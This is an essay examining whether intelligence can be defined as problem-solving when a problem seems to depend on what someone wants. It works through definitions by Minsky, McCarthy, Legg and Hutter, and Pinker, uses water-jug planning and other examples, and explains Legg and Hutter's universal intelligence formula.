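# Can intelligence be defined as problem-solving if a problem depends on what someone wants?

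## Intelligence as problem-solving and the objection from desire

Intelligence has no standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, drawn from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Some describe only a capacity of the mind. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge, and the psychologist L. M. Terman defines it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Many others define intelligence by results, so that a being is intelligent insofar as it can solve problems or reach goals.

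One objection to the second family is that a problem may depend on what someone wants. A locked door is a problem for someone who wants to enter the room, but not for someone who doesn't. If every problem depends on a want in this way, then anyone who defines intelligence as problem-solving has included wants in the definition, perhaps without meaning to. It is then unclear how the definition applies to a machine that solves problems but wants nothing.

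### Four definitions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the shortest of the well-known statements. In *The Society of Mind* (1985), he used "intelligence" in what he took to be its usual sense, "the ability to solve hard problems". He declined to offer this as a strict definition, and he answered objections from an imagined critic. The critic first suggests that coral animals must be intelligent because they build structures on a larger scale than the pyramids. Minsky replies that no oriole or beaver ever figures out how to build its nest or dam. Each animal only uses a procedure that its genes have built into its brain. The critic then argues that evolution must be intelligent, since it solved these problems. Minsky rejects this too, because people also use the word for swiftness and efficiency, and evolution is very slow. For Minsky, then, intelligence requires working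 out how to do something difficult, and doing so reasonably fast.

Minsky defined intelligence in terms of problems, but John McCarthy, another founder of the field, defined it in terms of goals. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes other things that help people achieve their goals, such as strong arms or money. He ascribed intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees, to people, many animals and some machines. He also admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

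Legg and Hutter based their own definition on what recurs in the definitions they had collected. They found that intelligence is a property of an individual agent (anything that acts on its surroundings and responds to them), that it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. From this they concluded: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they turn this definition into a formula, they point out that the usual definitions do not specify the goal and that individuals may have different ones. They expected some researchers to object to their wording, but in the earlier *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they described it as fairly mainstream.

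The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the fullest of the four statements. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he defines intelligence as "the ability to attain goals in the face of obstacles" through decisions based on "rational (truth-obeying) rules". He means that the decisions must be guided by the facts or by sound inference. A creature that watches three predators enter a cave and two come out, and then walks in as if the cave were empty, does not seem intelligent.

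All five authors treat intelligence as an ability to succeed at something, without specifying what. Their other requirements differ. Minsky requires the problems to be hard and leaves it to ordinary speakers to say which ones are. Legg and Hutter require breadth but set no separate condition on method, because they think wide success implies learning and understanding. Pinker does set a condition on method, so a creature that reached its goals by luck would not meet his definition, however often it succeeded.

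The other definitions in the collection differ sharply on whose goal counts, which is the difference that matters most for the objection. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, speak of behaviour appropriate to "the ends of the system". The psychologist Robert Sternberg speaks of skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". Howard Gardner, also a psychologist, speaks of problems and products that a culture values, so the people around the solver set the standard. More recently, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo identified four features that recur in many definitions: goal-directedness, generality, flexibility and learning from the past. But Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* requires only that the behaviour be appropriate to goals that the system "plausibly possesses", so somebody else has to judge what is plausible.

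### Romeo and the iron filings

Pinker took the part about obstacles from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), a textbook that helped found psychology as a discipline. James begins with iron filings, which fly to a magnet brought near them. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever, and none of them goes round the edge. Romeo, James says, wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, and with nothing in between he moves towards her in as straight a line. But if there is a wall between them, Romeo soon climbs it or finds another way to kiss her. The filings have a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents. With the lover, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

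He gives a second pair of cases. Air bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface, but an inverted jar traps them against its base, although they could escape by moving down a short way to the rim. A frog under the jar also swims straight up at first, but when it hits the glass, it explores until it finds its way down and around the rim.

James concluded from this that a performance is intelligent rather than mechanical if the thing performing it pursues a future end and chooses among means to that end. He called this "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". The behavior an observer sees is easily confused with the thought James supposes behind it. The observer sees a change of route with no change of destination, while James supposes that, in intelligent agents, an idea of the end helps determine what they do. In a 1999 lecture, published as *How the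 Mind Works* (2001), Pinker read the passage as identifying intelligence with the pursuit of goals by inference, or the satisfaction of desires by beliefs about how the world works. This reading emphasizes inner states more than the story of the wall supports, because in the story both Romeo and the filings "want" something, and they differ only in what they do at the obstacle.

James knew of cases in which an animal might solve a problem without a conscious desire. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of frogs and found that they often still escaped from under the glass, as if driven by a conscious desire for air. Goltz concluded that the frog's intellectual power must lie elsewhere in the brain. James reported the experiment but left open whether this conclusion fit the facts. He kept only the principle behind it, that action for an end with a choice of means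 is the sure sign of mind.

### The argument in steps

A detour impresses only an observer who has some idea of where the traveller is going. Pinker illustrates this with a toadstool, which would count as a genius if its goal were to sit exactly where it is. The objection from desire starts from this point and runs as follows.

(1) Intelligence is the ability to solve problems.

(2) A situation is a problem only relative to a desired state, which is a way someone wants the world to be, whether or not it is that way now.

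(3) A state is desired only if someone desires it.

(4) So one can ascribe intelligence only relative to what someone wants.

Many people who find this persuasive go further, and for that they need another premise:

(5) The one who wants must be the one who solves the problem.

(6) So what wants nothing is not intelligent.

Step (1) is Minsky's wording with the word "hard" removed. Step (2) rests on the standard account of a problem as a gap between the present state and a desired one that the solver does not yet know how to close. The definitions from McCarthy, Legg and Hutter, and Pinker mention goals explicitly, so an argument that starts from one of them is shorter and requires only the premise that a goal is always something somebody wants.

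The conclusion at (4) is one version of the *relativity claim*, the general claim that one can judge a system's intelligence only against some goal, whoever sets it. Step (4) adds that someone wants the goal. The conclusion at (6) is the *ownership claim* that a system is intelligent only if it itself wants the goal. According to (4), for every intelligent system *x* there is a goal *g* and a someone *y*, such that *y* wants *g* and *x* can reach *g*. The ownership claim adds that *y* = *x*. The addition does not follow from what comes before it, just as the fact that every employee works for somebody does not imply that all employees are self-employed.

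Writers on intelligence easily slip from one claim to the other, and Pinker does so within a page. He quotes with approval the science-fiction author David Alexander Smith, who said that convincing aliens "have to want something" and pursue it in the face of obstacles. This suggests that the goals must be the alien's own. A few lines later Pinker writes that the idea of intelligence is meaningless "without a specification of a creature's goals", but an observer or a designer could supply that specification. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is more guarded. He writes that if rationality is reasoning towards a goal, then there is no intelligence without goals, and he goes on to ask what the goals are. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) includes motivation among four properties that together suffice for intelligence under five established definitions. The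 others are predicting the results of actions, understanding causes and learning from experience. This claim is weaker than (6), since properties can be jointly sufficient for intelligence without each being necessary.

Part of the trouble is that people often use "goal", "desire" and "need" interchangeably. A goal is the condition against which someone judges success. The system may want it, someone else may set it, or an observer may attribute it to the system. A desire, or want, is a state of a subject that is satisfied when the world comes to match its content, though theories differ on what else a desire requires. A need is whatever a being requires to survive or function, whether or not the being wants it. A pupil at a chess lesson may have mate in three moves as a goal because the teacher set the puzzle, but desire only to go home. A patient may need an operation but not want it at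 all.

Pinker distinguishes less firmly between goals and desires. In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), he described desires as a kind of feedback, in which an agent senses the difference between its current state and a goal state and acts to reduce it. In *Deep Commonalities Between Life and Mind* (2006), he conceded that it would take a good philosopher to find watertight accounts of "goal" and "want" that cover minds, robots and genes.

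### A pocket calculator

A shopkeeper uses a pocket calculator to find the price of 48 boxes at 17 euros each, and it displays 816. If the goal is to show the correct product, the calculator has succeeded. A teacher who wanted a device that shows pupils the intermediate steps would count the same display as a failure, and the display would be irrelevant to someone who wanted a paperweight. Whether the calculator succeeded therefore depends on a goal, and here the goal comes from what the shopkeeper wants. The calculator needs a charged battery, but hardly anyone would say that it wants one, or that it wants the answer to be right.

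Suppose the calculator has at least a little intelligence. McCarthy's remarks lend this some support, since he thought that programs that perform impressively by well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent". Then (4) is true of the calculator and (6) is false, because its intelligence shows only relative to a goal that someone other than the calculator wants. This would be a contradiction only if (5) were true, and nothing in the first four steps supports (5).

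One can reject the supposition. Few people would now call multiplication a hard problem, so a follower of Minsky may say that the calculator has no intelligence, and a follower of Legg and Hutter may say that it has almost none because it does only one kind of thing. Neither reason depends on whether the calculator wants anything. Both reasons would fail if the device could also plan routes, trace faults in engines and prove theorems for whoever typed in the request, and it might do all this while wanting as little as before. McCarthy describes planning programs that work roughly this way. They take as input general facts about the world, facts about the situation and a statement of a goal, and they generate a strategy. Anyone who still refused to call a device with such a wide range of abilities intelligent would have to rely on (5) or on a requirement about method, such as Pinker's truth-obeying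 rules.

### Ability without pursuit

The calculator can still multiply after the shopkeeper has put it in a drawer for the night and nobody wants a calculation from it. People's abilities persist in the same way. A locksmith on holiday can open locks even when there is no door she wants opened. This is true because she would open a lock if she were given one and had a reason to open it.

This suggests a third option beside the two claims. Perhaps intelligence is a *conditional ability*, the ability to reach a goal if one were given it or came to want it. A system can have such an ability while pursuing nothing. The relativity claim survives in its general form, because an ability is always an ability to do something, and so its description still includes a goal. But the want is now hypothetical. Nobody, including the system and its user, has to have it when an observer ascribes the ability,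 so (4) is true only if "what someone wants" includes what someone might come to want.

Mental testing has long relied on a distinction of this kind, between how much a child can do and how much the child cares about doing it. The psychologist C. L. Burt, in a definition that Legg and Hutter include, called intelligence a quality that is intellectual and not emotional or moral, and added that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". On this view, a bored child who leaves half the paper blank has not shown a lack of intelligence, and a tester who learns of the boredom has reason to discard the score. Burt's practice does not address the extreme case, since every child he tested wanted something, and even the locksmith learned her trade when she wanted to get doors open.

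## What makes a situation a problem

Step (2) of the argument ties every problem to a desired state, and step (3) ties every desired state to somebody who desires it. Psychologists have included both ideas in their definitions of a problem. The German psychologist Karl Duncker wrote, in a monograph published in English in 1945, that a problem arises when a living creature has a goal but does not know how to reach it. According to Macmillan's *Problem Solving*, a textbook chapter, he studied how people find a way by giving them tasks with no clear route to an answer and asking them to think aloud. In a 1972 book, Newell and Simon similarly wrote that a person has a problem when he wants something and does not immediately know what series of actions will get it.

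Under both definitions, someone has a problem when they have an aim and don't know how to achieve it, but the definitions describe the aim differently. Suppose a teacher asks a chess pupil to find a mate in three, and the pupil would rather go home. The pupil has a problem under Duncker's definition, at least if a goal set by someone else can be a goal the pupil "has", but not under Newell and Simon's, which requires the pupil to want to find the mate.

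Newell and Simon also defined a problem without referring to what anyone wants. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), stating a problem means specifying a test that picks out solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means using the generator to produce a candidate that passes the test. For a bicycle lock with three dials, the test is whether the lock opens, and the generator could count from 000 to 999. Newell and Simon used this account to answer a riddle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for what he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it. They answered that someone who has a test can recognise a solution without having known it beforehand.

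In the next paragraph of the lecture, Newell and Simon mention wanting again. They write that "we have a problem if we know what we want to do (the test)" and do not immediately know how to do it. They therefore give separate accounts of stating a problem and having one. The problem of the three dials can be stated in a locksmith's manual that sits on a shelf, but somebody has the problem only if she wants the lock open. Step (2) is plausible for the problems people have, but less clearly true of problems that someone has only stated or that nobody has stated yet.

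### Four litres from two jugs

In automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that find sequences of actions, researchers state problems in a standard notation. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, sets it out before he criticises it. A problem is a triple:

*P* = (*s*₀, *g*, Σ)

Here *s*₀ is the initial state and *g* is the goal, a condition that only some states meet. Σ is a transition system, made up of a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the next state for each state and action. A solution is a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from *s*₀ to a state that meets *g*.

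Suppose someone has a tap, a drain, a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug, neither with any markings, and has to measure out 4 litres. A state is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*), with *x* litres in the small jug and *y* in the large one. There are six actions. One can fill either jug to the brim, empty either jug down the drain, or pour either jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The initial state is (0, 0). The goal is *y* = 4, since only the large jug can hold that much. The shortest plan has six actions:

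| Action | 3-litre jug | 5-litre jug |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the large jug | 0 | 5 |
| Pour the large jug into the small one | 3 | 2 |
| Empty the small jug | 0 | 2 |
| Pour the large jug into the small one | 2 | 0 |
| Fill the large jug | 2 | 5 |
| Pour the large jug into the small one | 3 | 4 |

The jugs, the tap and the starting point can stay the same while only *g* changes. If the goal is to have 2 litres in the large jug, the second action achieves it. If it is to have 6 litres altogether, a different sequence of three actions is enough (fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small one again). If it is to have both jugs empty, the goal is met at the start and there is nothing to do. If it is to have exactly 1 litre in each jug, no plan exists, because every action leaves at least one jug full or empty, and in the state (1, 1) both are partly full.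 The state (3, 4), which ends the search for 4 litres, is unsatisfactory to someone who wants the jugs empty.

Step (2) looks right so far, because nothing about the jugs makes one state the solution until someone specifies *g*. But the triple includes a goal without including anyone who has it. The six actions can reach sixteen states from empty jugs, counting the starting state, and any non-empty set of those states could serve as *g*. That makes 65,535 possible goals, most of which presumably nobody has ever wanted. The jugs therefore support the general relativity claim but not step (3).

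A want often explains why *g* is what it is. Rapaport (1982), in *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, imagines someone who needs to know the side of a square plot of 4 square feet to buy fencing. The equation *x*² = 4 has two solutions, 2 and −2, but only the first is useful to the buyer. Adding the condition that *x* is greater than 0 rules out the second. Once that condition is part of the problem, anyone can solve it without knowing about the fence. Borasi (1986), in *On the nature of problems*, an article on mathematics teaching, distinguishes between a task's formulation, its context, its set of suitable solutions and the methods of approaching it. The fence belongs to the context, which the triple does not include.

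In other problems, the want is harder to set aside. Reed (2015) contrasts puzzles, whose initial state, goal and legal moves are well defined, with design problems, whose initial, goal and intermediate states are incompletely specified. A client who asks an architect for a comfortable house may not be able to say what would satisfy her until she has rejected three drafts, so her reactions are the only test of the design. But someone else, such as a jury in an architectural competition, could judge the drafts instead, and the architect's task would be much the same.

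### When the solver already knows how

Someone who wants 4 litres of water and has memorised the six actions has no problem, because she can simply pour. This follows from the second condition in Duncker's definition, but many writers drop that condition. Macmillan's chapter uses following clear directions to school as an example of a well-defined problem, although a pupil with clear directions knows exactly what to do. The planning notation drops the condition too, since nothing in the triple indicates whether the solver already has a plan. In *Problems into PROBLEMS*, an essay on teaching academic writing, Williams suggests why usage varies. He thinks cognitive scientists treat a problem as a task because they are mainly interested in how rats and people solve problems, and much less in how they find or experience them.

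This condition matters for the definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems. If a situation is a problem only for someone who does not already know how to solve it, people who learn more have fewer problems. A chess beginner may puzzle for ten minutes over a position in which a grandmaster sees the mate at once. The number of problems someone has also rises with the number of things she wants. A man who takes up sailing acquires new problems without becoming more intelligent, and he would lose them if he sold the boat. Counting the problems a person is working on does not help either, because a slow solver may work on one all week. The only count that could measure intelligence is the number of problems a person could solve if she had them, so what it measures is a conditional ability.

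Taken literally, the definition also seems to imply that a being that knew at once how to do everything would have no intelligence. It would never be ignorant of the means, so it would have no problems to solve. One way to avoid this result is to count a task as a problem if most people would not know how to do it. This fits Minsky's phrase "hard problems", but it would also count a device as intelligent if its makers had stored all the answers in it. Another way is to require that a being once found the method itself. That excludes the device, but it also excludes Minsky's oriole, which never worked out how to build a nest.

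Newell and Simon took something like the second way. In their chess example, anyone who knows the rules can test for checkmate, but nobody can generate only winning moves. Players have to generate possible moves and judge them by rough, often mistaken estimates. Newell and Simon concluded that for a system with limited processing resources, intelligence "consists in making wise choices of what to do next". On this view, a system shows intelligence by finding good candidates early in its search. The account still needs a goal, because which choices are wise depends on the test, but it works equally well whether or not the searcher cares about winning.

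### Reasons for a goal

Cox thinks that triples like the one for the jugs describe puzzles rather than problems, because they specify arbitrary goal states and give no reason for wanting them. His example is the blocks world, a simple setting in which planning programs rearrange toy blocks. A program given the goal of putting block A on block B will pick up A and stack it, and if someone then moves the blocks, it will adapt its plan. It does both only because a human gave it the goal. Cox writes that the justification for calling the situation a problem "remains in the head of the researcher".

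Cox then lets the blocks form a house and asks the program to put a pyramid on top as a roof, to keep the rain out. The movement is almost the same as before, but Cox says that water getting into a person's living space is a problem, whereas stacking random blocks is not. He uses "puzzle" more narrowly than Reed, by whose standard the roof is also a puzzle if someone has specified the starting point, the goal and the legal moves.

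Instead of the triple, Cox proposes that a situation is a problem for an agent when there is a significant risk that the agent will lose some of its ability to achieve its present or future goals, or to choose and carry out particular actions. In one of his two main examples, a builder's house has no roof yet. The missing roof poses no such risk while the weather is dry and she lives and keeps her possessions safely elsewhere. If she moves her possessions in, rain can ruin them, and with less property she will have fewer choices. In the other example, a house loses value because the neighbours leave their lawns uncut and abandon cars in the street. Cox says this is a problem for the owner even if she does not want to sell, because it limits a goal she may form later.

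The second example counts against step (3) as it stands. Nobody in the story wants a sale, yet the fall in price seems to be a problem for the owner. It seems like one because she might come to want the money. Suppose she has irrevocably promised the house to a trust that will knock it down and plant trees. She cannot sell it or borrow against it, and the lower price may even reduce her taxes, so it is hard to say what her problem is. Cox's example shows that a problem need not involve a desire someone has now, but it still seems to involve one someone could have.

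The idea of restricted choice faces a similar difficulty, because a restriction alone does not make a situation a problem. Almost every event rules out some action. When a council fences a quarry, residents can no longer walk over the edge, and few of them will regard this as a problem. Cox can answer that the loss is not significant, but to separate significant losses from trivial ones, he needs a way to tell which goals matter. The obvious way is to consider what the residents want or are likely to want. Considering what they need, such as staying alive, might also work.

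The definition is also too narrow to use in defining intelligence. It would make crosswords, chess endings and nearly all the items on an intelligence test puzzles rather than problems, because nothing of value is at risk in them. If intelligence were only the ability to solve problems in this sense, most of what psychologists have tested for over the past century would not be intelligence. Cox can accept that puzzles take some intelligence and still maintain that recognising a problem and forming a goal in response is a further ability.

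He illustrates that ability with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. The program that controls it starts with the goals of clearing two areas and having the vehicle stored at the end. On the way it detects an unexpected mine outside the shipping lane. Cox says that this mine poses no problem to friendly shipping, but the program still forms the goal of avoiding it. A second unexpected mine lies inside the lane, where it is a problem for the ships, and the program forms the goal of clearing it. The two mines differ only in where they lie, and the lane matters because somebody wants to bring ships into the harbour. The vehicle presumably has to avoid the first mine because an explosion would end the mission. By Cox's definition, that mine should then be a problem for the vehicle, though not for the ships. His definition makes it natural to ask whose problem it is,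 but no part of the triple records the answer.

### Problems that nobody wants solved

Williams argues without reservation that whether something is a problem depends on what someone wants. A problem consists of a condition and a cost, and the person with the problem must find the cost undesirable. A flat tyre on the way to his wedding is a problem for a man who wants to get married, but a solution if he is going only because he promised. Williams argues that even a painless disease that will kill the man tomorrow is not by itself a problem, because although he may not want to die tomorrow, he is unlikely to worry about it if he is due to hang this afternoon.

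In some other cases, the desire is harder to find. Suppose first that a woman has a tumour that nobody has detected. She feels well and has no desires about a tumour she doesn't know about, but a doctor who finds it will say that she has had a serious medical problem for months. Williams has a good reply. The woman already wants to go on living, and the tumour threatens that. The world can fail to match a desire without the person noticing, as when a letter she wants to arrive is lost in the post.

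The reply does not cover every patient. A newborn with a faulty heart valve presumably has no desire to survive, because it has no idea of surviving. The problem is not just the parents', since the valve would be no less faulty if they were dead. It is a problem for the child because the child needs the valve to work. So undetected illness is a counterexample to step (3) only in the unusual cases where the patient wants nothing that the illness threatens.

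If a plant can have a problem, the problem must come from what the plant needs. Few people think that a tomato plant in an abandoned greenhouse wants water, but many would say that it has a problem when the soil dries out. The work of the American philosopher John Dewey gives this way of speaking some support. In a passage from 1910 that Williams quotes, Dewey found a genuine problem wherever something "perplexes and challenges the mind", which excludes plants. In his *Logic* of 1938, however, he located the doubt in the situation itself, arguing that people are doubtful because their situation is unsettled. He compared such a situation to hunger, an imbalance between an organism and its surroundings. He also held that an unsettled situation becomes a problem only when someone begins to inquire into it. On this view, the plant's situation is unsettled even though the plant wants nothing,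 but it is not yet a problem because no one is inquiring into it.

Bertrand Russell objected that Dewey's definition of inquiry, as the ordering of an unsettled situation, would also cover a bricklayer with a heap of bricks. The example raises a difficulty for the idea that a situation can be unsettled by itself, because the heap is unfinished only for someone who wants a wall. A plant that needs water is a better case for Dewey, since it will die without it whatever anybody wants.

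Saying that the plant *would* want water if it could want anything does not save step (3). We can only find out what a tomato plant would want by looking up what tomato plants need, so the imagined desire adds nothing. Nor does it help to say that the drought is a problem only for the gardener. If the same drought kills her bindweed, she will be pleased, but it will be as bad for the bindweed as it was for the tomatoes.

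Even writers who define problems by desire sometimes rely on need. The textbook chapter *Problem Solving* defines a problem as "any given situation that differs from a desired goal" and recommends this definition for discussing evolutionary adaptation, although a species of finch has no desires. Williams remarks in a note that hibernation has drawbacks and benefits for bears and squirrels, and these can hardly depend on whether a squirrel finds hibernation undesirable. If we grant that the plant has a problem, step (3) is false. This does not affect the general form of the relativity claim, because a need is always a need for something. The plant needs water to live, and living is the standard by which we judge how it is doing.

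An exam question brings in a norm. Suppose an exam asks when two trains will meet, and one candidate doesn't care and plans to write her name and leave. The question is still a problem with a correct answer. The examiner may hope she gets it right, or may hope that a hard question will separate the strong candidates from the weak, but the marking scheme is the same either way. Old exams still contain problems long after the examiners have died and the candidates have left.

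*Glossary of Terms Used in Solution Engineering* (Nickols, 2024) allows for this by describing a gap as a difference between actual and "required or desired" conditions. The philosopher of science Thomas Nickles gives a fuller account. His 1981 paper contains 33 criteria for an adequate theory of problems, according to *CIRS*, a bibliography of curriculum research. In the definition that Williams quotes, Nickles describes a problem as a demand to achieve a certain goal, together with constraints on how one may achieve it. In the exam, the demand comes from the exam paper, and the constraints include the speeds of the trains and the distance between them.

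A demand is different from a desire. A tax form demands answers that perhaps nobody in the tax office wants to read. Exams and tax forms exist because people once wanted something, such as qualified engineers or revenue, but it doesn't follow that anyone desires each state that meets the norm. The exam question is therefore a counterexample to step (3) as well. It is not a counterexample to Newell and Simon's 1972 definition, because the indifferent candidate ignores the problem on the exam paper and does not *have* it in their sense.

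The last case is a mathematical question that nobody has asked, which Karl Popper thought could already be a problem. He argued that people invented the counting numbers but did not decide which of them would be prime, so the numbers came with unsolved problems that people could only discover. Similarly, he thought a biologist can reconstruct with hindsight what problem an organism was solving, even if the organism was not conscious of it. Rapaport observes that people like to believe mathematical problems have solutions before anyone has found them. His exception is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither imply nor contradict. But that is also a fact about the axioms, whether or not anyone wants to know it.

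On Popper's view, too many things count as problems. Nobody knows whether the digit of π in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place is even or odd, yet no mathematician would list this among the open problems of the subject. It seems to differ from a deep question about primes because people who understood the deep question would want the answer. Williams makes this point about the stars. He does not know how many there are, but he has no problem, because he doesn't care. An astronomer who does not know has a serious problem, because she needs the number to work out how much matter there is in the universe, and from that whether the universe will expand forever.

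It may be possible to find a stricter standard than interest. Harbecke, in *Was ist ein philosophisches Problem?* (2024), defines a philosophical problem as a set of propositions that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The set must be minimal, which means that the contradiction disappears if one removes any member, and some of the propositions must be non-empirical. The problem of free will fits this pattern:

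- Earlier causes settle everything that people do.
- Nobody acts freely if earlier causes settle what he does.
- People sometimes act freely.

Any two of these sentences are consistent, but all three together are not, whatever anyone wants. Harbecke also requires a discussion in which people argue against some of the assumptions in the set, so a contradiction that nobody has noticed would not yet count as a problem. A contradiction is a defect only by the standard that one's beliefs should be true together. Someone who is happy to believe all three sentences still violates that standard, so here too a norm can take the place of a desire.

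For questions that nobody has asked, the best substitute for an actual desire is a hypothetical one, which someone would have if she understood the question. But someone might want almost anything. Someone might want any of the 65,535 results with the jugs, perhaps to win a bet, and someone might bet on the digit of π. If step (2) requires only a state that somebody *might* desire, it requires no more than a goal, and step (3) no longer restricts anything. The argument then reaches the relativity claim in its general form but no longer shows that anyone has to want the goal.

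### Keeping a state and avoiding one

Apart from the question of who wants the desired state, the standard account misses problems in which that state already holds but will not last unless someone acts. A woman halfway along a tightrope is upright and wants to be. There is no gap between her present state and the desired one, but she has a problem if she does not know how to keep her balance. The triple also gives the wrong result, because the goal already holds in *s*₀ and the plan with no actions therefore counts as a solution. If she follows that plan, she will fall. This difficulty did not arise with the jugs, because the water stays where it is until somebody moves it.

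Nickols sorts goals by whether we have a condition and whether we want it. We try to achieve a condition we want but don't have, preserve one we want and have, avoid one we neither want nor have, and eliminate one we have but don't want. The standard account fits achieving and eliminating, because in both cases the present state is the wrong one. To cover preserving and avoiding, it has to compare the desired state with the state that will come about if the solver does nothing. Cox's definition handles these cases better than the triple does, since he asks what the agent is at risk of losing. A problem still requires a goal, though. An acrobat about to lose her balance, for example, has no problem with it if she means to drop into the net at that moment.

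Sometimes the difference between achieving and avoiding is only verbal. Williams notes that the same cost can be described as a threatened loss or as a benefit not yet gained. If astronomers count the stars, they will learn the fate of the universe, and if they don't, they will never know it, so their goal can be described as gaining knowledge or as avoiding ignorance. The two descriptions are interchangeable when only the final result matters, but not when the goal concerns everything that happens on the way.

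Suppose that the person with the jugs lives in a drought and wants 4 litres without tipping any water away. The plan in the table fails because its third action sends 3 litres down the drain. Every other plan fails too, because filling the jugs and pouring between them can produce only eight states: (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5), (0, 5), (3, 2) and (3, 5). None of them has 4 litres in a jug. The jugs and the amount of water she wants have not changed, but a problem with a six-step solution has become one with no solution. Stating the new problem requires making *g* a condition on the whole sequence of actions and states instead of the last state alone. Researchers who train learning systems can often express such goals through reward, a number that the system receives after its actions.

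Goals of this kind also make success harder to recognize. If an observer finds 4 litres in the large jug, he has some evidence that somebody knew what to do. If he finds only that no water has gone down the drain, he cannot tell whether someone took great care or never turned on the tap.

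## Measuring intelligence over many goals

The jugs and the tap allow 65,535 different goals. To measure how good somebody is with jugs, a tester can set each goal in turn and average the results. Averaging over all goals is the main reply to the relativity claim. If a score covers every goal, it should no longer matter which goal anyone has in mind, and people could call a system intelligent without adding "at chess" or "by our standards". The best-known attempt at such a score is the formula that Legg and Hutter built from their definition of intelligence.

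*Universal Intelligence* first explains why it needs goals. It grants that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense with no objective, or with no desire to use its intelligence, but says that "the agent's intelligence would be unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". This reason concerns what a tester can find out, since the locksmith on holiday keeps her skill even when nobody can see it. It supports measuring intelligence by goals, but not the ownership claim, because a goal supplied by the tester will do just as well.

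The tester still has to convey the goal. Building it into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and cats. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* instead uses reward, as animal trainers do. A dog that works for biscuits always has the same goal in a narrow sense, but the trainer can give biscuits for any trick she likes.

### The formula term by term

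Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent, which they write with the Greek letter upsilon, as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

Here Σ is the ordinary sign for a sum, and the sum runs over environments μ.

π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does given everything it has observed, done and received so far. The formula doesn't restrict how the policy works, so π could be a learning program, a table of stored answers or a person pressing keys.

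An environment μ is also a rule that determines the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history. The rewards come from the environment, so the environment includes the goal. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments, although the board and the moves are the same. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification, because a reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the world, and the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that assigns rewards based on the state of the world. They don't give the agent full control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum.

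*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that rewards never be negative and never add up to more than 1. They use the expected total because success in a single case can be luck. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots him for it. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive, but nobody would call his answer more intelligent.

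*K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent people also favour simplicity. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

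The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the limit on rewards. No single environment, however well designed, would be enough to measure intelligence. Alexander (2019) proves this in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* for agents and environments without randomness. For any agent in any such environment, another agent can earn the same total reward by repeating the first agent's sequence of actions while ignoring everything it observes.

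The formula gives simple environments the most weight, even though Minsky spoke of "hard problems". A complex environment can also be easy, because it may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward under these same weights, scores highest. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, since no program can compute *K* in general. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing agents on a large sample of environments.

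The formula doesn't require an agent to want anything. The environments supply the goals, and a policy gets the same score whether the agent following it cares about the rewards or collects them by rote. Each *V* is what the policy *would* earn in a given environment, and no agent ever meets more than a few of these environments. So Υ measures a conditional ability in the sense of the first section.

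### Two buttons

A small example shows the effect of averaging. Suppose two environments each offer two buttons, A and B, for ten rounds. In environment 1, pressing A gives a reward of 1 and pressing B gives none. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. (Real programs would be longer.) We use the average reward per round to keep *V* within the limit of 1.

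A policy that always presses A averages 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, so it scores 0.25. A policy that always presses B scores 0.125. A learner that presses each button once and then sticks with the better one presses the wrong button in one round in ten in either environment, so it scores 0.9 × (1/4 + 1/8), or 0.3375.

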